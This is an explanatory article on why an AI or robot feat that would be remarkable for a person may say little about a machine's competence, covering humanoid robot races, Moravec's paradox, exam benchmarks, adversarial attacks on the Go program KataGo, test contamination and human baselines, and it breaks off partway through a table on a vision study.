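# Comparing AI and human achievement: why a feat impressive for a machine may not be impressive for a person

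## What is being judged when a machine's feat is called impressive?

Comparing artificial intelligence (AI) and human achievement means judging how good a machine's result is when the usual standards come from people. AI systems have beaten champions at chess and Go, passed professional examinations, reached medal scores at the mathematical olympiad and proved theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades. Each feat is a particular result on a particular occasion, and news reports tend to compare it with the best that a person has done. That comparison can overstate a machine's achievement, because some things that would make a person famous are routine for a machine. It can also understate an achievement, because some things that any healthy adult can do have taken engineers decades, and a machine that does them slowly and badly may still be a landmark.

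A road race in Beijing is a useful example, because its fastest robot went from a slow jog to beating the human world record within a year. In April 2025 a local development agency held a half-marathon (21.1 kilometres) for humanoid robots, which are built roughly like people. Twenty-one robots started and six finished. The fastest, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). It averaged just under 8 kilometres an hour, and many of its rivals fell over or spun out of control. In April 2026 more than 100 robots took part. Lightning, a self-navigating robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human world record, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon a month earlier, was 57:20. The fastest man in the human race that day, running in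 a parallel lane, took 1:07:47.

Sprinting went the same way. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025, the winning robot ran 100 metres in 21.50 seconds, according to New Scientist's *On your marks, get set, fall!* (2025). At the second Games, a year later, the mark fell to 9.39 seconds, then 8.86, and on the last day Tiangong Ultra won the final in 8.64, as Reuters' *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m* (2026) reported. Usain Bolt's human record, from 2009, is 9.58. (Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives the best time of 2025 only as "over 12 seconds". The drop is steep on either figure.)

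### Why a car at the same speed impresses nobody

Lightning averaged about 25 kilometres an hour, and Tiangong Ultra about 42 over its 100 metres. A car reaches these speeds on a residential street. It is also a machine that is faster than Kiplimo, but nobody would report that as news. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had something similar in mind when he compared the half-marathon to the old races between horses and cars, in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026).

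That speed is harder to reach on two legs than on wheels. A car keeps its wheels on the road and stays upright when it stands still, and engineers had worked out how to drive one at 25 kilometres an hour before 1900. A running humanoid leaves the ground with each stride, lands on one foot and has to catch its own weight before the next stride. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the sprint a significant milestone because of this difficulty, and not only because the robot beat a human. As a two-legged machine speeds up, balance, control, the shock of each footfall and the strength of the parts all become harder problems, so a fast time is evidence that somebody has solved them.

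Whether a given speed is a landmark therefore depends on the class of machine, and somebody has to choose the class. The organisers of the Games defined theirs in the rules, which, according to Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, require a torso, two arms, two legs, an onboard power source and no trailing cables. Wheels would have made the sprint easy and pointless. The half-marathon officials also distinguished between robots that found their own way and those steered by people, and their scoring rules favoured the first group. Another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but a person was steering it by remote control, so Lightning took the title with a slower time.

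The choice of comparison group also changes the verdict on a slower robot. In September 2026, researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology described in *Nature* a four-legged robot, RAIBO2, that had run a marathon in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds. That is slightly faster than the average human runner but less than half Lightning's pace. The achievement was finishing on one battery charge, as Krywko reported in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*. RAIBO2 goes roughly three times as far per charge as other four-legged robots, while the humanoids racing in China had needed several battery swaps from a crew jogging alongside. RAIBO2 is therefore more impressive than Lightning if legged robots are judged by endurance, but its run doesn't count as a feat of autonomous navigation because a human operator steered it throughout.

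The *machine baseline* is what earlier machines of the chosen class could do at the same task. A machine's feat counts as progress only relative to this baseline. The *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. "Faster than Bolt" uses a human baseline, and "less than half of last year's time" uses a machine baseline. A headline that gives only a human baseline leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know.

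### Four judgements in one word

People who call a feat impressive may mean that it goes well beyond what earlier machines had done, or that it would rank high among people. They may also be inferring what else the performer can do, or saying that the result is worth having, whoever or whatever produced it.

With a human performer, these judgments seldom need to be separated. In the same month as Lightning's run, Sabastian Sawe of Kenya ran the London marathon in 1:59:30, the first official marathon under two hours. *How AI is transforming human robots* (Powrie, 2026) sets his run beside the robot race. Every earlier holder of the record was a person, so by beating all previous performers Sawe also ranked first among people. Anyone would also conclude that he is healthy and disciplined and would do well over other distances. Only the worth of the result is a partly separate matter, because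 a marathon has no practical product and spectators value it because a person ran it. In surgery or bridge design, the best performer usually produces the most valuable result too.

The Beijing races come out very differently on the four.

| | Half-marathon, April 2025 (2:40:42) | Half-marathon, April 2026 (50:26) | 100 metres, August 2026 (8.64 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over earlier machines | Large: first humanoids to finish such a race | Large on the clock, small in method | Large on the clock |
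| Rank among people | Low: a slow jogger's time | Above the world record | Above the world record |
| Evidence of other abilities | Little | Little | Little |
| Worth of the result itself | Little, beyond lessons for the builders | Some, if the hardware finds other uses | Little so far |

Between the two half-marathons, the robots went from the bottom of the human range to above the top of it, but the evidence about their other abilities hardly changed. Roboticists disagree about the entries on progress and worth, so those entries need some defending.

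Measured by finishing times, progress in 2026 was huge, since Lightning needed less than a third of the previous year's winning time. But the science did not impress Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University. He and Jonathan Hurst had helped build Cassie, a two-legged robot that ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021. Its builders trained it in a physics simulation, where falls do no damage. They used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards a control program when it handles the body well, making the rewarded behaviour more likely. Fern told Scientific American that robots like Lightning were probably trained with the same technique, and he credited the new speed to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". Hurst believes that Cassie's run was the first time a two-legged robot had controlled its own running gait outdoors using this method, and he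 guesses that perhaps six people in the field noticed.

On this account, the larger advance in method came in a run that almost nobody saw, while the run that drew worldwide attention in April 2026 made a known method fast and reliable. That still seems to count as progress. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, pointed out that motors could already manage short distances but that heat stopped them over long ones, a problem Honor solved with liquid cooling. However, "better than earlier machines" can refer to the result or to the idea behind it, and the April run was a clearer improvement in its result than in its idea.

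People in the industry also expected the sprint record. In October 2025 Wang Chuang, an executive at the robot maker AgiBot, forecast that robots would outrun Usain Bolt at the next Games, because robots can improve rapidly once manufacturers optimise them specifically for running (Peng, 2025, *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says*). Manufacturers did so. Honor, for example, lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). Wang's forecast came true ten months later, for the reason he gave, which is fair evidence that insiders regarded the record as a question of effort.

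Rank among people is the easiest of the four to determine, and it made the headlines. But Lightning hit a barricade in the last stretch, fell, and continued only after its handlers stood it up again. All the robots ran a rehearsed course with support crews behind them, and only 38 per cent of the entries ran without a remote pilot. The time of 50:26 is still fast, but "above the world record" compares only the two runners' times, not the conditions in which they ran.

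Brooks complains that a machine's performance on one task "fools us into thinking" that it has a person's general competence. The robot sprinters at the 2026 Games gave his complaint some support. Any person who can run 100 metres can also stop, but most of the robots that ran on the first day ended by crashing into a padded wall, and one caught fire, as Randolph described in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*.

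The last thing to judge is the worth of the result. Nobody needs a robot to cover 21 kilometres of mapped road, and Brooks saw nothing in the race that any application could use, because it involved no safe contact with people. Du Xiaodi, an engineer at Honor, told the Associated Press, in *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), that the cooling system and the sturdier structure might carry over to industrial machines. Du has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible if heat was the bottleneck, and a factory robot that can work longer without overheating would be useful. Fern doubted how any of this would turn into productivity and profit. Hurst's own company has spent much of the past two years getting one humanoid to work safely in a warehouse, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to get from running a race to doing a job.

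Hong called the sprint a milestone and Brooks called the half-marathon a stupid publicity stunt, but they were mostly answering different questions. Hong was judging progress, in this case what it takes to make two legs move that fast. He went on to say that the harder questions were whether robots can stop safely, notice obstacles and recover from mistakes. Brooks was judging general competence and usefulness. Each could accept nearly everything the other said. Brooks and Hurst do disagree, about where the races lead. Hurst thinks that the field has reached the scale at which the hard work can begin, and that dismissing the robots now is like faulting the first cars for not flying. We will eventually learn who is right from whether robots do useful work among people, not from race times.

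### The reverse case

Ding described a bias that leads people to assume, wrongly, that outrunning a human must be harder for a robot than folding laundry. People make this assumption because they judge how hard a task is for anything by how hard it is for humans. This method is just as unreliable for tasks that people find nearly impossible.

A woman who multiplied two twenty-digit numbers in her head, or recited a telephone directory with 100,000 entries from memory, would astonish an audience. A cheap phone can do the multiplication in far less than a thousandth of a second and store the directory in about three megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph, assuming about thirty characters an entry. The phone outperforms everyone who has ever lived at these tasks, but it does nothing new for a machine, since computers have handled such jobs for more than half a century. A listener could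 reasonably infer from the woman's feat that she has an extraordinary memory or has practiced some technique for years, and would expect her to be good at related things, but nobody infers anything from the phone's feat.

The worth of the result is a separate matter. The product of two numbers is equally correct whether a prodigy or a phone worked it out, and cheap, reliable arithmetic has been one of the more useful things machines have supplied. It became useful without being impressive in any of the other senses, except for its rank among people, which nobody mentions any more. The recited directory is worth almost nothing as a result, because the printed one already exists, and people admire only the performer.

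### From robots to software

Most of the feats that people now argue over come from software, which has no body to measure and no obvious class to put it in. A *model* here is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. *Training* it means changing those numbers automatically, over many examples or attempts, until the model does well, as happened with Cassie in the physics simulation. *Running* it means having the finished model do a task. Both take *compute*, the amount of computation used, and either can be expensive. A *language model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text and that produces text, including computer code and mathematical proofs.

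Researchers compare such systems mainly by *benchmarks*. In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers and one point for each correct answer. Global Times cited analysts who considered the robot Games an all-round benchmark for robots, which stretches the term a little. The half-marathon comes fairly close, since the distance stays the same each year and robots are scored by their time, with an adjustment for remote control.

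A benchmark makes the machine baseline easy to establish, because anyone who still has last year's model can run it on the same tasks and compare the scores. The human baseline takes more work, because someone has to decide which people to test, persuade them to do the same tasks, and record how much time, help and practice they had.

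## Why does one feat say less about a machine than about a person?

Brooks complained that when a machine succeeds at one task, people are tempted to credit it with a person's general competence. That inference is mostly sound when the performer is a person. It is reasonable for trading firms to recruit olympiad medallists, even though the job involves no olympiad problems, because people who do very well at one hard mental task tend to do better than average at others. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren with high marks in one subject tended to have high marks in quite different ones. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests they tried. The correlations varied in size but were rarely negative, even between tests with no obvious connection, such as vocabulary and completing a series of shapes.

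How much one feat tells us about a person's other abilities depends on how strongly those abilities correlate. Suppose that scores on two tests follow bell curves and correlate at r = 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A woman scores three standard deviations above the mean on one test, which about one person in 740 manages. Her expected score on the other is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 93 per cent of people. If r were 0.3, her expected score would be 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 82 per cent. People vary widely around these averages, so a chess master who can't do algebra isn't very surprising, but a chess master is still more likely than not to be better at algebra than a random stranger.

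Psychologists disagree about why the correlation exists. Good health and good schooling probably help with many tasks at once, and one brain has to learn them all. Whatever the cause, the correlation describes a human population, and the inference works for the woman because she belongs to it. The inference fails for a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic far beyond three standard deviations above the human mean but has no vocabulary, because its makers gave it only one ability.

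Language models are a less clear case, because they learn many skills from the same text, and models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others. But Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that this correlation holds within a population of models, which changes with every release. A high score in law is therefore some evidence that a model will beat other models in chemistry, but much weaker evidence about how its planning compares with a lawyer's. When Romero and colleagues put several abilities on scales calibrated to people, current models scored higher in knowledge than in the other abilities. A person with that much knowledge would usually have had to reason and plan well to acquire it.

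### Moravec's paradox

The best-known claim about the mismatch comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old (quoted in Rickard, *Moravec's Paradox*).

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and avoiding obstacles for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and badly, so an engineer has much less to match. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to "little ripples on the surface of a deep, turbulent pool". People can calculate only by concentrating hard enough to still the pool, which an abacus doesn't have.

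A skill's age can't fully explain why it is hard for machines to reproduce. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He proposes that a skill is hard to reproduce if it is old and being better at it mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Vision and movement meet both conditions. He suggests that communication came under little evolutionary pressure until human culture took off, because being good at it brings few benefits when nobody else is.

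Erdil also has a plausible explanation for why the paradox surprises people. We judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers exceed the typical one. Walking and seeing look easy because nearly everyone does them about equally well, while mathematics looks hard because a great mathematician may produce ten times as much as an ordinary one. But if people differ little at a task because selection has already pushed everyone close to a high standard, machines should take over the tasks with large differences early. In December 2024, Erdil forecast that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

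Some critics doubt that there is a pattern to explain. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as putting twenty names in alphabetical order, and others are hopeless for both, such as forecasting the weather on a given day next year. Researchers rarely write about either kind. Anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks, on which people and machines differ, will find that what is hard for one is easy for the other, even if the two find the same things hard over the full range of tasks. This objection seems right against the strong claim that whatever is hard for us is easy for computers. It is weaker against the narrower claim about perception and movement, since well-funded roboticists have worked on both for decades.

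The events of 2026 mostly support the narrower claim. AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while Hurst's company was still working to get one humanoid to operate safely in a warehouse. Running fits the claim less well, because it is an old skill that must have mattered a great deal for survival, yet humanoids now run faster than any person. They reached that point years after machines had beaten the champions at chess and Go, so the order still fits Moravec, but "difficult or impossible" no longer describes moving on two legs. The phrase is more accurate for the other things a small child does with her body, including stopping, which most of the first-day sprinters at the 2026 Games could not do.

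### Does human difficulty predict machine errors?

A better test than listing striking contrasts is to measure how hard each question in a fixed set is for people, then see where the machines go wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) did this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, with 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. The questions covered additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, the geography of cities, science, and text editing such as rearranging a list. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people likely to fail it, and calibrated the scores with a survey. They put the questions to the models in 15 wordings per task.

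For every model family and task except BLOOM on addition, correct answers became rarer as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty does help predict how machines perform. But the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent even at the simplest level, and only GPT-4 on easy science questions was almost perfect. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor were mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but failed at "Add 3913 and 92", then got it right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". We would assume that a person who could add 50-digit numbers could also add four-digit ones.

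These models date from 2020 to 2023. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but as anecdotes, which give no error rate. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on recent models. The researchers obtained 7,485 questions from the examining institute, with the results of nearly 120,000 sittings by students, and tested 13 models on them. Examiners wrote the questions to test future doctors, so nobody picked them to make people and machines look different.

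The best models made very few mistakes. On the text-only questions of the first exam, which students take after their second year, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.6 per cent and the average student scored 71 per cent. Cirkel and colleagues then ranked the questions by how difficult they were for students, and separately by how difficult they were for models. The two rankings correlated at only 0.32 on the first exam and 0.33 on the second.

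With a correlation that weak, students and top models mostly struggle with different questions. On the first exam, at least 70 per cent of students missed each of 128 text questions, and GPT-5.4 answered 99.2 per cent of those correctly. At least two of the top models missed each of 93 questions, and the average student got 56 per cent of those right. Only 12 questions were on both lists. If the lists were unrelated, about four would be on both by chance, so there is some shared difficulty, but a student's failure on a question is a poor predictor of whether a strong model will miss it.

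Romero and colleagues read the wider evidence more optimistically. They argue that human and machine errors do correlate if researchers measure difficulty well, and they cite Zhou's results in support. The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile. Zhou's questions ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty will predict something over so wide a range. Exam questions vary much less in difficulty. The models also got so few of them wrong that chance probably has a large effect on which ones count as hard for models, and this lowers the correlation. Human difficulty seems to predict fairly well whether a machine will struggle with a broad kind of task, but it is much less useful for predicting which particular questions the machine will get wrong.

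### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish between what speakers know, their *competence*, and what they produce, their *performance*. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. On a test, performance is what someone or something does, and competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines in *PNAS* in 2020. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that a score may fail to reflect competence because testers give the task to people and machines in different ways.

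Unequal conditions can hide an ability. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model has learned English grammar. If she asks it which of two sentences is correct, it may well answer wrongly. But language models assign probabilities to text, so she can also check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, and that may be the grammatical one. Asking the question adds a second task, talking about grammar, which the model can fail even if it has learned the grammar. Ying and colleagues cite Hu and Levy (2023), who showed that the two methods are not equivalent, and Hu and Frank (2024), who found that such additional demands can mask what a model can do.

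A machine can also pass a test by using a shortcut, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists use short stories to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In a typical story, Anna puts her chocolate in a box and leaves, Ben moves it to a cupboard, and the child has to say where Anna will look. In early tests, language models seemed to do nearly as well as people on such stories. Follow-up work found that this success was brittle, which Romero and colleagues take as a sign that the models relied on shallow heuristics. If Anna watches Ben through a window, the right answer becomes "the cupboard", but a model that has only learned how these stories usually go will still answer "the box". A child who passes the original test may also get this version wrong, but rarely for that reason, since few children have read thousands of copies of the story.

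A machine can be competent without working the way people do. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against assuming otherwise, because that treats the human method as the only real one. A calculator adds in binary, which schoolchildren don't do, but it really can add. Ying and colleagues similarly distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also reproduce people's errors and uncertainty. A theorem prover doesn't need to be human-like. The shortcut in the chocolate story is bad because it gives wrong answers as soon as the story changes, and it would be just as bad if children used it.

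### Go programs that lost to a simple trick

A case from the board game Go shows how much performance and competence can differ, even in a system that plays better than any person. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A group of stones comes off the board when it has no empty point left beside it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free program by David Wu, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search tries out continuations. Programmers measure the search in *visits*, and more visits generally mean stronger play.

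Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. They trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started from random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. It learned only from its own moves, and when it planned ahead it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

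An early version of the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game under a scoring rule that favoured the adversary. That worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and the researchers blocked it by forbidding premature passes. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

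| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go very badly. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the team's records in *Human games*. So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals. Among human players this would be very strange, because someone who can beat professionals can also beat anyone a novice can beat.

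People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on a public Go server. He won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. A much weaker amateur, ranked 5 kyu, reported success with the same trick, according to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. The trick also works on other top programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

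KataGo was strong despite this weakness. In July 2026 South Korea's Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In the deciding game he had five hours on his clock, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The handicap gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99 per cent chance of winning before his first move. He won by 11.5 points in a quiet contest for territory. Shin still needed a two-stone head start to win, whereas an amateur using the trick had beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones.

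KataGo's developers began to patch the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched program, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings of stones.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own patch, which by then had been in training for much longer. A new attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even at 65,536 visits. Another attacker exploited a different weakness in an earlier version, tricking it into giving away two stones for nothing, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. For the next defence, an attacker and a defender took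 turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender handled the old attacks well, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits.

For the last defence, they replaced the network's design. KataGo's network evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that spans half the board. So they trained a program that used a *transformer*, a design that can relate distant points directly. It reached professional level but was still vulnerable to the attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, which cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. However, they measured this on 24 games from the original adversary, and Tseng's defences also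 did well against old attacks but failed when somebody trained a new one.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defences, Wu gave a plausible reason why the problem persists. Rings rarely arise when the program plays against itself, so it gets too few examples to learn from. They also come in very many variations, and what the network has learned about ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well enough. A person who has learned to count the empty points around a group can also count them around a ring.

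No human champion has had to face an opponent who practised for months against a frozen copy of her brain, and people may have blind spots that such an opponent would find. It is therefore reasonable to excuse KataGo for having some weakness, but this one is harder to excuse because people can easily teach novices to avoid it. Pelrine also kept winning with the same idea, whereas a human opponent would probably have caught on after a game or two. By the standard of the previous section, KataGo has real competence in nearly all positions that arise in normal play, but lacks it in some positions where any human of its strength would be safe. Its wins over professionals gave no indication of which positions these were.

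### When the same test measures different things

People who write tests for people have a name for the property that fails here. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if it measures the same trait in the same way in both. Equal ability must then give an equal chance on every item, whichever group the test-taker comes from. In symbols,

P(correct on item *i* | ability θ, group *g*) = P(correct on item *i* | ability θ).

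If one group of children knows cricket and another doesn't, two children from different groups who are equally good at arithmetic have different chances of solving an arithmetic problem about cricket scores. The one who fails may just not know the game. If a test has many such problems, equal total scores no longer indicate equal ability.

The German medical exams appear to violate invariance between students and models when a question includes a picture, so a single number for "medical knowledge" cannot describe a student and Claude Opus 4.6 equally well. On the first exam, the average student scored 71 per cent on text questions and 64 per cent on questions with images, while Claude scored 99 and 82.5 per cent. Pictures made students about 1.2 times as likely to answer wrongly, and Claude more than 23 times as likely. Cirkel and colleagues caution that such ratios exaggerate the difference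 when the starting error rate is tiny, but Claude also lost more than twice as many percentage points as the students. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only about two points, so the size of the distortion also depends on the model.

A test question can also mislead because its author made assumptions about people that may not hold for a machine. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest. AIME forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. This does not matter for human contestants, who could work through harder numbers with more time. But Bean and colleagues warn that a model's score on such problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models have struggled with.

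The clearest reason a test score can be weaker evidence of ability for a model than for a person is *contamination*, the presence of test questions in the model's training data. If a model has memorised the answer to a question, it will almost certainly get it right whatever its ability, so the question doesn't measure that ability. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a test and can solve 60 per cent of the questions that are new to it. It will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 per cent. A student who scores 80 per cent without having seen the test is a good deal better at solving new questions. Students also cram from old papers, but few can retain thousands of answers, and examiners write new questions partly so that memorising old ones isn't enough.

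Many benchmark questions may already be in a model's training data. About 38 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse human exams or other existing material, which makes this more likely. Cirkel and colleagues cite a check of MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, that looked for shared runs of eight words and found traces of 99.21 per cent of the test questions in Dolma, an open collection of training text. A shared run of words does not show that the answer was there too, or that any model memorised it, and Dolma is only a stand-in for the training data that companies keep private. Still, the check means that nobody can treat those questions as unseen. Rewording them, a common remedy, can make the overlap harder to detect without removing it.

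The German questions were a better test because the institute restricts access to them, although earlier studies had obtained German exam questions through educational platforms. The best models still answered more than 98 per cent of the text questions correctly. If contamination were the main reason for high scores on medical exams, scores should have been noticeably lower on this set.

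## Which people, tested how, stand for human level?

The German medical exams had an unusually good human baseline because many students had answered the same questions under exam conditions. But a model that beats the average student on the first exam has only beaten people two years into a medical course. Working doctors know far more medicine but have probably forgotten some biochemistry, so they would have to retake the exam for anyone to know how the model compares with them. The term "human level" is therefore unclear unless we know which people took the test and what they had to do.

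### One bar exam score, four percentiles

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. A percentile is a *norm-referenced score*, meaning it only gives a rank within a reference group, so the same answers can result in a different percentile when the group changes.

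In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez examined the comparison group behind GPT-4's 90th-percentile score. The group seemed to be people who had sat the exam in Illinois in February. Most law graduates sit it in July, and those who fail try again in February, so the February group contains many people who have already failed. Martínez recomputed GPT-4's rank against other groups.

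| Reference group | Rank on the whole exam | Rank on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | – |
| July test-takers | below the 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row. The last two rows are rougher because Martínez had to make assumptions about how people's scores were distributed.

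Which row matters depends on the question. A percentile isn't needed to tell whether GPT-4 could have got a licence, since 298 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. Testing specialists call a score *criterion-referenced* when they compare it with a fixed standard like this one. But many readers probably took "90th percentile" to mean that GPT-4 knew more law than nine lawyers in ten. The last row comes closest to testing that claim, and it shows GPT-4 as average overall and poor at essays, which resemble a lawyer's work more than multiple-choice questions do. Martínez also found problems with how the essays were marked, so even the 298 is less certain than it looks.

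### Two hours of practice or a world record

Researchers who teach machines to play video games have a formula for human level. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, described a DeepMind program called DQN that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen and the score. A point in one game isn't worth the same as a point in another, so they converted each result:

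normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the program's average score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the average score of a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. A program that plays no better than chance gets 0, and one that equals the tester gets 100. Mnih and colleagues counted 75 or more as human level, and DQN reached that in 29 games.

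One of them was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. That gives DQN a normalized score of 100 × 399.5 / 30.1 = 1,327, or about thirteen times the tester's margin over random play. However, the game has two walls of bricks worth 432 points each, and expert players have cleared both for the maximum of 864. If the human in the formula is one of those experts, the same DQN result gives a normalized score of 100 × 399.5 / 862.3 = 46, well below the threshold of 75 for human level.

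Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed using world records in this way in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* The change isn't entirely fair to the machine, because a record is the best result from many attempts by many people, while DQN's 401.2 is an average and it had to stop after five minutes. On the other hand, two hours of practice is about what a curious adult might do over a weekend, and nobody would use her score to represent what people can achieve at Breakout.

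The formula can also give a misleading score when the tester is bad at the game. In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257 and the tester scored 17,298, only 1,041 points more. DQN scored 42,684, which gave it a normalised score of 2,539, its highest in any game. The score is that high mostly because the formula divides by the tester's small margin over random play. In 2020 DeepMind announced that a later program, Agent57, had beaten the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in an enlarged set. Agent57 was an advance on earlier programs, but the benchmark was still the score of a tester with a little practice.

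### The same questions under four viewing conditions

Even if everyone agrees on which people to test, the verdict can depend on how they take the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much. They studied *vision-language models*, which take in both pictures and text, using questions about pictures, such as whether a cup stands to the left or the right of a plate. They drew 96 items at random from each of ten benchmarks, 960 in all, and cut each question down to two possible answers, so that guessing would get half of them right.

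A hundred people answered online and 20 in person. Another 33 answered 192 of the items with all the original options, usually four. The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials. Each item appeared in four conditions, which varied how long people saw the picture and whether they read the question before or after it. The short exposure was 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too brief to move the eyes. A meaningless pattern then covered the screen so that nobody could keep inspecting an afterimage.

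| Condition | Picture shown for | Question first shown | Accuracy, 960 items, two options | Accuracy, 192 items, original options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% | 41.1% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% | 41.5% |
| Free viewing | As long as the person liked | After the picture | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| Guided search | As long as the person liked | Before the picture | 81.0% | 57.8% |

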